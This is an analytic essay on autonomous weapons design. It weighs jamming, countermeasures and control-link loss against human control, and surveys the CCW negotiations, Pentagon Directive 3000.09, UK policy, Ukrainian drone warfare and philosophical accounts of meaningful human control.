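# Jamming, countermeasures and human control in the design of autonomous weapons

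## What jamming, countermeasures and human control mean for a weapon's design

Armed forces steer many of their drones, and some of their missiles, over a control link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection between a weapon and its operator. The link lets a person watch through the weapon's camera, pick the target and call off the attack. But an adversary can attack the link or the operator. Jamming covers a radio or navigation signal with noise so that the receiver cannot pick it up. An autonomous weapon system can work without the link because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Without a link, however, nobody can correct or stop it, and an adversary may still be able to fool its sensors.

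Engineers, officers, lawyers, campaigners and governments disagree about how a designer should settle this trade-off. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they gave a group of governmental experts two more years to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), from the Turkish outlet Anews, reports that it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding.

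### One attack, step by step

When a crew launches a drone at an armoured vehicle some way behind the front, either a person or software can carry out almost every step between launch and impact.

| Step | What happens | What a person may do | When this needs a control link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | The drone flies to the area | Plan the route beforehand, or fly by hand | Only for flying by hand or changing the route |
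| Search | Sensors scan the area | Set the area and time limit beforehand, or watch live | Only for watching live |
| Identify | A person or software classifies an object as an armoured vehicle | Judge the picture, or check the software's answer | Whenever the picture comes from the drone in flight |
| Select | A person or software picks this object and not another | Pick the target | Unless the person picked it before launch |
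| Approve | Someone authorises force against it | Approve or refuse | Unless approval came before launch |
| Steer to impact | The drone closes on the target | Steer, or watch and call off the attack | For both |
| Assess | Someone establishes what the drone hit | Study the last images, or those from another aircraft | For the drone's own images |

Military writers call this sequence the kill chain. Almost none of it needs a link unless a person has to act on something learned after launch. When a crew fires a missile at a fixed building, it has already identified, selected and approved the target, so the missile has no link for an adversary to jam. Moving targets are harder because, after launch, an armoured vehicle may drive off and a bus may take its place.

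The law also requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, accordingly counted intelligence collection, context analysis and the proportionality calculation among the processes that make up military control, and asked whether people need to control all of them equally. People can do much of this work before launch, when a jammer cannot disrupt it, but they cannot then account for what changes in the last minute before the strike.

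### What a designer wants, and what it costs

Resilience is the ability to complete a mission despite jamming, damage or the loss of operators. Resistance to countermeasures is a separate goal, although the two overlap. A countermeasure is anything an adversary does to make a weapon miss, stop or strike the wrong thing, including jamming, decoys, camouflage and spoofing (feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real). A drone that is resilient enough to fly through jamming can still be fooled into striking a plywood copy of a tank.

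Human control concerns whether the people responsible for an attack understand it well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for its effects. A weapon can give them a great deal of control and still fail to reach its target. The US Department of Defense's governing directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has separate provisions for human judgment, adversaries' countermeasures and robustness against failure.

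Suppose the operator has marked the vehicle and approved the attack, and the video freezes when the drone is three seconds away. The drone then follows its lost-link behaviour, which the weapon's designers had to choose long before.

A designer can make the drone break off any attack that its operator can no longer see. The drone will then fail whenever the adversary places a good enough jammer beside the target.

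The designer could instead have added terminal guidance, onboard steering over the last stretch to the target, so that software tracks the marked vehicle and completes the dive even if the video is lost. But without video, the operator will not see an ambulance pull up alongside or the crew climb out with their hands raised, and could not call off the attack anyway. If the software loses track of the vehicle, it may also steer toward a similar object nearby, a mistake that an operator with working video might have caught.

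If the drone loses the marked vehicle, a bolder designer might let it search for another that fits its target profile, the sensor description of what a weapon may attack. More flights will then end in a hit, but in some of them the drone will hit something that no person chose.

A tougher link or a cable keeps the operator connected for longer, but it adds weight, shortens range or costs more money, and the weapon still depends on a person whom the adversary may find and kill. The length of a gap in control matters at least as much as its existence, because little can change on a road in three seconds, but the whole scene can be different after ten minutes.

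### Navigation, terminal guidance and target selection

People use the word "autonomy" for several of these design choices, which causes a good deal of confusion. Autonomy in navigation gets a weapon to an area without a pilot, for example by using onboard cameras when jamming has blocked satellite signals. Autonomy in terminal guidance steers the weapon near the end of its approach, usually after a person has marked the target. Autonomy in target selection means that sensors and software pick the object to attack. This last kind is the only one in which the person who activates the weapon does not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) put this feature at the centre of the debate.

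Resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. A drone may find its own way to a destination and still need an operator to select and approve the target, as Outlook India (2026) explained. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief on the war in Ukraine judged full autonomy rare and found that designers mostly use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. The "last-mile" drones in that war, which the Hungarian site Qubit described in *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), are an example of this use, since software takes over the final approach.

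The hard cases lie between terminal guidance and target selection. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, operators had directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then appears to have picked out a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. This finding rests on wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. People who think an operator need only choose the place will call this a form of guidance, while those who want a person to choose the object will say the machine selected the target.

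If automating navigation and terminal guidance is enough to get a weapon through jamming, an armed force can have most of the resilience it wants while a person still chooses every target. Otherwise, the military pressure to let the weapon choose targets is much stronger.

### Semi-autonomous, autonomous, and the loop

Writers usually try to draw this line with two terms. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, and so are most homing missiles. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon's version of this definition, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons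 that an operator supervises and can override.

In September 2026 the governmental experts in Geneva agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), observed that the word "capable" is broad. Read literally, it might cover a separate sensor merely because its data could be used in an attack. It would also seem to cover a drone whose crew never switch on its autonomous mode.

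The "loop" labels describe a person's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or overrides attacks after activation. Missile defences on warships are the standard example of a human on the loop. *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* (Știrile ProTV) quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), who pointed out that against a very fast missile the crew only supervise and do not approve each interception.

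These labels are useful, but states have never agreed on them as legal categories. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traced the idea to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. That division worked for simple machines, but DiNapoli argued that for complicated ones, a person's place depends on what one counts as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, and on the loop if it means keeping the distance to the car ahead. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed "wingman" aircraft that take general instructions from a pilot flying nearby. One could likewise describe that pilot as in the loop or on it, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

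The drone with the frozen video has the same problem. Its operator was in the loop when deciding to attack but not during the last three seconds. DiNapoli also objected that the labels set no standard of quality. An operator who approves a blurred picture in half a second counts as in the loop, as does one who has watched the target for an hour.

### A thin link and a new phrase

For years, American drones flew in skies with no hostile aircraft and little interference. Kelsey Atherton argued in the trade publication C4ISRNET in 2018 that these conditions made remote piloting possible. By then, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) to develop software that would let groups of drones keep working where interference rules out remote control.

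The analyst Paul Scharre told Atherton that CODE's developers should count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, roughly the speed of a 1990s modem. In principle, that allows a snapshot of about 12 kilobytes every other second. This is too little to fly a drone by hand, but a commander could perhaps follow what the drones were doing and send short instructions. Atherton described this as a shift in the human's role from pilot to supervisor. Designers may well have to plan for a link that still works but carries very little data, as well as for losing the link entirely.

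The phrase "meaningful human control" is a few years older and came out of an argument about British doctrine. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation. It thought this would be legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly, but expected that to be very difficult.

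In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British organisation Article 36 argued that the law needs moral judgement from people, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Under its minimum requirements, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. By November 2013 Article 36 had raised the issue with diplomats in Geneva in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013).

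The phrase caught on, partly because it was vague. UNIDIR noticed that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" and that they meant different things by control. Some thought an operator had to monitor the weapon and make each critical decision, while others thought good design and predictable behaviour could be enough. UNIDIR also asked how anyone could exercise such control once an adversary had jammed the link, which is still an open question.

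Governments have since tried other wordings. The Geneva talks settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required kind of control vary with the weapon and its use. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) recorded that delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025. The United States uses "appropriate levels" of human judgement and France uses "appropriate control" by a commander, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. The older phrase is also still used, for instance in the full title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference.

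People now take four competing positions on what a designer should do. Supporters of onboard autonomy want a weapon that can finish its mission without any link. Others think people can exercise the judgement that matters before launch, by choosing the target or the kind of target, the area and the time limit, and need not stay connected afterwards. A third group wants an operator to stay connected until impact and be able to call off the attack, even if some attacks fail as a result. Advocates of prohibition, including the ICRC in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and restricts the rest.

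## The case for putting autonomy on board the weapon

Drone makers, officers, ministers and analysts who want weapons to work without a control link mostly start from the same four premises:

1. A capable adversary will attack the link and will sometimes succeed.
2. The adversary will also hunt the operators, who are scarce and slow to replace.
3. One person cannot steer many weapons at once, and factories now turn out cheap drones by the million.
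4. The adversary will not hold back from using autonomous weapons.

Supporters of onboard autonomy conclude that an armed force that needs a live operator for every attack will lose to one that does not. They therefore argue that at least some weapons should be able to finish a mission alone, and many think this should include choosing the target.

In *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, Clayton Swope (2024) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington argued for onboard autonomy because a commander can never count on having the link for the coming mission. He expected American engineers to keep improving their defences against jamming, but a technique that works one week may be obsolete the next. Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can go on fighting, whereas a remotely operated machine stops working.

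Links also fail when nobody is jamming them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, gave an example in Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, an interview recorded in April 2026. A drone diving towards a target on the ground may drop behind a hill, a wood or the curve of the earth, and its pilot then sees nothing for the last 20 to 60 metres.

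The case for autonomy depends most on the premise that the communications link is unreliable, because the other premises are much weaker without it. If the link were dependable, operators could work hundreds of kilometres from the front, where they would be much harder to hunt, and software could do the flying while a person approved each attack. An adversary's autonomous weapons would also give it less of an advantage over a force that could always communicate with its own weapons. The case for autonomy would then rest on attacks that come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to look at each one.

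Where terminal guidance is enough to get a drone through jamming, an unreliable link does not justify letting the drone choose the target. Supporters of letting the drone choose must also argue that people often cannot mark the target in time.

### The hunt for drone crews

Since 2024 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has been attacking Ukrainian forces well behind the front. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. In Russia's Kursk region, the pressure became so severe that Ukrainian troops eventually withdrew. The 70% figure is not a rate for the whole army, but it shows how quickly a unit can lose the operators its drones depend on.

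Ukraine has few people to replace the pilots it loses. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. Frontline units have 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have only 30%. Wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation, so they may now lose a leg to an injury that surgeons could once have repaired. Azhnyuk estimates that a new pilot needs a couple of months of training.

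Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". In the near term he wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately he wants full autonomy. Both would protect crews. With remote control, an operator in a distant city can still choose the target and call off the attack, provided that communications keep working over the longer distance. Full autonomy removes the need for those communications, but it also removes the operator from the attack.

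Ukraine has already shown that distance can help protect operators. In late 2025, its armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while operators controlled them from safe locations and crews reloaded them every 48 hours. The loss of operators is therefore a good reason to move people away from the front, but it is a reason for autonomous weapons only where the control link cannot cover the distance or where there are too few people to operate the weapons even from safe locations.

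### One operator, many drones

Azhnyuk's economic argument is about that shortage of people. By his figures, Ukraine made about four million first-person-view drones in 2025, and its public target for 2026 was seven million. A trained pilot flies each drone through its onboard camera and may spend 30 minutes getting it to its target. With full autonomy, a soldier would mark two places on a smartphone, "we are here" and "the bad guys are here", and the drone would fly out, find the enemy, drop its bombs, record the damage and come back.

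Azhnyuk put the gain at ten thousand times. A hundred times as many people could use such a drone, because they would not need pilot training. Missions would succeed ten times as often, and each drone would be ten times as useful, because a bomber can return and fly again, unlike a one-way drone. These are a manufacturer's round numbers, and multiplying them also multiplies any exaggeration in them. But a gain is plausible, since electronics are much cheaper than pilots. His company put the cost of its terminal guidance module at roughly $70 per drone, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*.

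This argument does not depend on jamming. When interviewers asked Azhnyuk about drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, he said that a cable makes the link tougher, while AI replaces a human. He added that AI could control hundreds of cabled drones in place of 100 operators.

However, most of the labour that Azhnyuk wants to save is flying, and software can fly a drone without choosing what it attacks. Suppose that a flight takes 30 minutes and that a person needs one minute to study a picture and approve or refuse the attack. If software did all the flying, one person could handle 30 drones in the time a pilot now spends on one. This would need only a link that can carry a picture and a short reply, though the person might consider the thirtieth attack less carefully than the first.

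Air defence is the best example of the argument about numbers. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argued that, in a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting the system fire within fractions of a second under preset rules. People run out of time to approve each interception even if the link is perfect. But an interceptor's proper targets are uncrewed aircraft flying towards a place the defender wants to protect, which is a very different situation from a drone searching a road for vehicles.

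### An adversary that will not hold back

Azhnyuk argued that if an army's enemy had an AI command system that worked a thousand times faster than the army's own officers, the army should catch up. He thought the safety of such systems was very important, but that thinking about it should not slow their development. Swope similarly argued that neither Russia nor China appeared to share American hesitation about lethal autonomous weapons. When a House of Lords committee urged the British government to "proceed with caution", ministers replied that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

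There is some evidence that Russia is moving in this direction. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to the Ukrainian defence forces, described a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own. It neither sent nor received signals, so there was no link to jam. It is unclear how much humans are involved in operating Russia's better-known Lancet drones.

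But Ukraine may have used such weapons before Russia did. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relayed a claim, still unconfirmed, that drones tested by Ukrainian forces around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. If this is true, Russian officers can justify their own programme with the same argument about an unscrupulous enemy. Since both sides can make the argument, it explains their haste much better than it justifies it. It also depends on the other premises. If autonomous weapons worked badly, an enemy's haste to field them would be no reason to do the same.

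Swope also argued that jamming usually disrupts the jammer's own drones and radios, which need the spectrum too, but that a side with autonomous weapons has less to lose. Swope therefore thought Russia and China would probably be more willing to jam as much of the spectrum as possible once they had such weapons. Their opponents' remotely operated weapons would then fail more often, making human control harder to maintain and giving the opponents a stronger motive to make their weapons autonomous too.

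This is a forecast, and Swope gave no example from an actual war. I expect the effect to be weaker than he suggested.

Armed forces use the spectrum for more than controlling weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, allots over £5 billion to autonomous systems by 2030 and £7.5 billion over four years to the digital networks and "targeting web" that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. A force that relies on these networks would do itself a lot of damage by jamming the whole spectrum, even if none of its drones needed an operator.

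### London and Washington

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials wanted to make that involvement optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that a human must always be in the loop, but that commanders must be able to remove the human when required, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He said this was consistent with existing policy.

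He may have been right, because the policy leaves room for interpretation. It does not require a person to choose every target, and Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. But Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it neither had nor intended to develop fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as those without context-appropriate human involvement. A minister who wanted to go further could either abandon that commitment or keep its wording but treat much less human involvement as appropriate.

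The government's stated position has not changed so far. After Britain joined the consensus in Geneva on preparing a new instrument, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must still have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. In its investment plan, the government gave £100 million to a new body, Taskforce RAID, whose projects include AI-enabled swarms, and promised a policy framework for responsible use. The campaign group Drone Wars UK objected in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that ministers had exempted the taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls, and that the ministry had replaced its AI ethics panel with a new expert group.

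US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have its own budget, military career paths and power to buy equipment. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the interim effort to prepare for it. The target date for the command is 1 October 2027. Until then it remains a concept, as the National Law Review pointed out, and some of the powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The Army has moved faster. A day after Hegseth's speech, its acting secretary ordered autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems into service by the 2028 fiscal year.

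Hegseth's main reason was the speed of adaptation. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he took the lesson of Ukraine to be the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than the superiority of any one type of drone. The measures he announced concern organisation, money and careers. They do not settle who must approve an attack, but one of them could still affect human control. Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and to expand the ones that do well, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Commanders can count successful strikes quickly, but may need weeks to establish that a strike hit the wrong people, if they ever do. If the Pentagon judges weapons mainly on early results, it will tend to favour the ones that seldom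 withhold fire.

### Military need and the law

If all four premises are true, they show that an armed force has a powerful reason to want weapons that can finish an attack alone, but not that any particular attack by such a weapon is lawful. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* explains that legally required precautions include doing everything feasible to ensure that the target is a military one. A jammer beside a building may stop an operator from seeing the building, but it doesn't show who is inside. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but warned that doing so could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

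In defence of lethal autonomous weapons, Swope observed that no law prohibits them. That answers people who think the whole class is already illegal, but not someone asking about a given strike. He also argued that people make mistakes too, sometimes out of revenge, which a machine does not feel. Azhnyuk predicted that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they will cause more unintended harm. He noted that a mortar round may land half a kilometre from its target. These are claims about error rates. A drone that steers accurately is no improvement on an inaccurate mortar if it picks the wrong target, and neither man offered figures for how often software does that.

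Azhnyuk's comparison with artillery is a better reply. He said that a person makes the decision when launching an autonomous drone, just as a gunner does when firing a shell, and nobody expects the gunner to confirm that decision when the shell is 500 metres from the target. If a commander has good reason to believe that an area contains only enemy forces, the legally required checks may have taken place before launch. Swope's proposal to build weapons with two modes fits this reasoning, since a commander could keep a person in the loop by default and switch to full autonomy only where conditions allowed it.

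But this reply supports a much narrower claim than the four premises seemed to support. Azhnyuk said that parts of the Ukrainian front have virtually no civilians left, and accepted that a counterterrorist operation among civilians involves "a different level of responsibility". The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia where a Russian drone killed three civilians was plainly not an empty battlefield. The artillery comparison is also inexact, because a shell goes where the gunner aimed it, while an autonomous drone searches an area and selects a target.

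These replies also rest on a simpler argument about survival. Azhnyuk said that someone facing a wolf in a forest deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace afterwards. It is easy to see why a Ukrainian would think so, and why a country under invasion would accept risks that others would refuse. But the civilians whom a drone might hit by mistake pose no such threat, and the law protects them whichever side is fighting for its survival.

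Some of the people building these weapons in Ukraine are more cautious than the argument would suggest. DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people, but has left out automatic firing. Vadym, who runs the company and did not give the BBC his surname, said the software might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since they may wear the same uniform. He said DevDroid could enable the feature, but first needs more experience and feedback from ground forces about when it is safe. The risk of misidentification applies at least as much to civilians. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, thought a human should make the final decision where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be involved, with AI making it "easier to decide".

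Despite his confidence, Azhnyuk compared autonomous drones to self-driving cars, which arrived far later than their makers had promised because they had to handle so many rare situations. He said his company has found a very large gap at each level of autonomy between a prototype and a product ready to be made in the millions.

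## The case for exercising human judgment before launch

Azhnyuk defended autonomous drones by comparing them to a shell, which a gunner decides to fire but cannot control afterwards. The comparison also suggests a different view of human control, in which a commander exercises judgment by deciding before launch what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions, even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards. If judgment before launch is enough, a weapon without a link can still be under human control, and much of the designer's trade-off disappears.

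Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks along five kilometres of road. The villagers left weeks ago, the drone must stop searching after 40 minutes, and it may attack only at night. These conditions still hold if the control link fails at takeoff. The commander does not know which tank the drone will hit, or exactly when, so it matters a great deal how far the conditions limit what else it could hit.

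### Writing the rules and firing the weapon

Nathan Wood (2026), of the Hamburg University of Technology, has defended this view for weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. Article 36 and others demand human control over each individual attack. Wood called this demand a ban in disguise, because a weapon that selects and engages targets without a person can never meet it. The demand would also rule out missile defences that few people object to, and perhaps ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads over an area. Wood added that an "attack" in the law of war can be an operation larger than a single strike, so a commander might control an attack without controlling every hit.

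Wood borrowed a distinction from Sean Welsh for his own account of control. People write the weapon's rules in the policy loop, and the weapon carries them out in the firing loop. Wood thinks only the policy loop matters for control. People can choose a weapon with too short a range to reach a distant city, or too small a charge to bring down a large building. They can set the time and place of the attack, write the target profile, list objects the weapon must never strike, and decide how confident the software must be before the weapon fires. Each choice rules out some possible results. Wood says the weapon extends a person's will when the remaining results are close enough to what that person wanted.

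Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Whoever deploys it should keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says that whoever deployed it had control and knowingly took a risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing.

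Two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, set a higher standard. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons and its actions trace back to a person who understands them. They conclude that autonomous weapons fail the first condition. Wood replies with an example in which a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, and the cold harms a visiting colleague who has a medical condition. Wood says that the owner fully controlled the thermostat but forgot about the colleague. He adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to moral reasons, since that is the job of the people who use them.

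The thermostat example does show that someone can control a machine and still use it badly, but this makes Wood's conclusion weaker than it first appears. He accepts that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. By that standard, proving that a commander controlled an autonomous weapon establishes whom to blame if it kills the wrong people, but not whether the commander should have launched it.

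Article 36 wanted the phrase to require more. A commander can meet most of the group's minimum requirements before launch, but not the requirement to know why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A commander who launches a drone to search for targets cannot know this, because no object has been suggested yet.

Wood said that his argument should not necessarily be taken as a case for such weapons, and that other legal and moral principles may rule some of them out. He assumed that the people deploying them are competent and act in good faith. He excluded weapons that keep learning in the field, called for narrow limits on area and time, and expected precautions to grow with the distance between release and impact. His argument depends heavily on these conditions, because without them "the commander set the rules" could describe a drone with a vague target profile and a whole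 province to search.

Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets to people. A person who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer and may defer to it, whereas someone planning an autonomous attack has to think through the targets, bystanders and limits in advance. But a commander can also use recommendation software to plan an autonomous attack. If the commander accepted its search area and target profile without much thought, the judgment before launch would have the same weakness.

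### Grenades, shells, missiles and mines

Wood's strongest evidence is that soldiers already use many weapons that they cannot recall.

| Weapon | What the user settles beforehand | What is still open | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade | Which room it goes into | Who is inside and where the fragments fly | Seconds |
| Artillery shell | The aim point | Who has moved there, and how far the shell strays | Usually a few minutes at most |
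| Fire-and-forget missile | Usually a particular target or group | Whether the missile finds that target or something near it | Seconds to minutes |
| Anti-tank mine | A spot on the ground | Which heavy vehicle drives over it, and when | Until someone clears it or it stops working |
| Searching drone | Target profile, area and time limit | Which object it attacks, where and when | As long as its settings and endurance allow |

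Wood is right that control does not always require contact. In every case, something remains undecided after release, and nobody concludes that soldiers have no control over grenades. But the comparisons do not show that setting a target profile and an area gives a commander as much control as a soldier has when throwing a grenade. The soldier has just seen the building, and the grenade cannot go on to search another one.

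The fire-and-forget missile is a better match when the flight is short and the crew has already found the target. The Department of Defense counts such missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets, so the classification depends partly on the crew's preparation.

The mine is the closest precedent for an autonomous weapon, since anything that fits a crude profile can set it off after the person who laid it has left. It is also the least reassuring one. States restricted mines under the same 1980 convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons, and most have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they go on killing people long after the soldiers have gone. Wood mentioned only anti-tank mines, which a person on foot will not normally set off, though a bus or a tractor might. The experience with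 mines suggests that a time limit on an autonomous weapon must be short and must work reliably.

### What American policy requires

US policy has relied on human judgment before launch for years, although American officials often describe it differently. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, explains the policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, and some autonomous weapons must also pass two extra reviews by senior officials. Horowitz set out to correct three common beliefs about the directive. It does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, require a human in the loop, or limit research, prototypes or experiments. Its drafters left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose.

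Horowitz explained that the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. He would also drop the "loop" labels, except for nuclear weapons, where American policy is to keep a human in the loop.

Horowitz's examples get steadily harder. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American warships since 1980, normally has a person in direct control. When more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can handle, the operator switches it to automatic. He next imagined an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications do not work. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz thinks it differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker.

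He then imagined a later version of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen with orders to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The commander who approved the mission would be responsible for what the wingmen did. He thought an autonomous tank would be harder still, because it could meet so many kinds of object and situation, and expected it to need much more human oversight. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to accept on a "cleaner" battlefield. Showing that software can recognise ships or aircraft is easier than showing that it can judge whether a particular person is a combatant.

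Horowitz's missile is a small step if its crew has already detected the aircraft it will look for. If the crew fires it into an area hoping it will find something, the missile takes over a search that a person used to do, and "smarter" understates the change. His account of responsibility has a similar gap. A commander always authorises the force, but one who approves a single attack on one airfield knows far more about what will happen than one who approves a month of searching for targets.

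Pentagon officials have not made the policy any clearer. In June 2026 one said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was responding to a Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, on a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had revised in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The official may have described current practice accurately, but if Horowitz is right, the directive would not stop the Pentagon from changing it.

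### The directive, clause by clause

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons partly by how specifically an operator selects the target before launch. If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous. A model of tank is too general to count as a "specific target group", so a weapon sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised defences, such as those that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people.

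The directive's central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons and does not mention a control link. Human Rights Watch objected that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 revision had removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that this was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. American diplomats had said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. That flexibility is reasonable, but it also makes the clause very hard to violate.

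The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. Its list of causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications, so a weapon that flies through jamming and then attacks a decoy has still failed. But the directive says that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets", so the Pentagon accepts some risk of hitting the wrong thing in return for a useful weapon.

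The directive's clause on time and area is its best support for judgment before launch. A weapon must complete its attack within a timeframe, an area and any other relevant limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon with no working link can only end the attack. In my earlier example, the drone would have to stop after 40 minutes even if its software had just found something that looked like a tank. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a weapon to search a large area for a day can meet this clause as easily as one who allows it ten minutes on an empty road.

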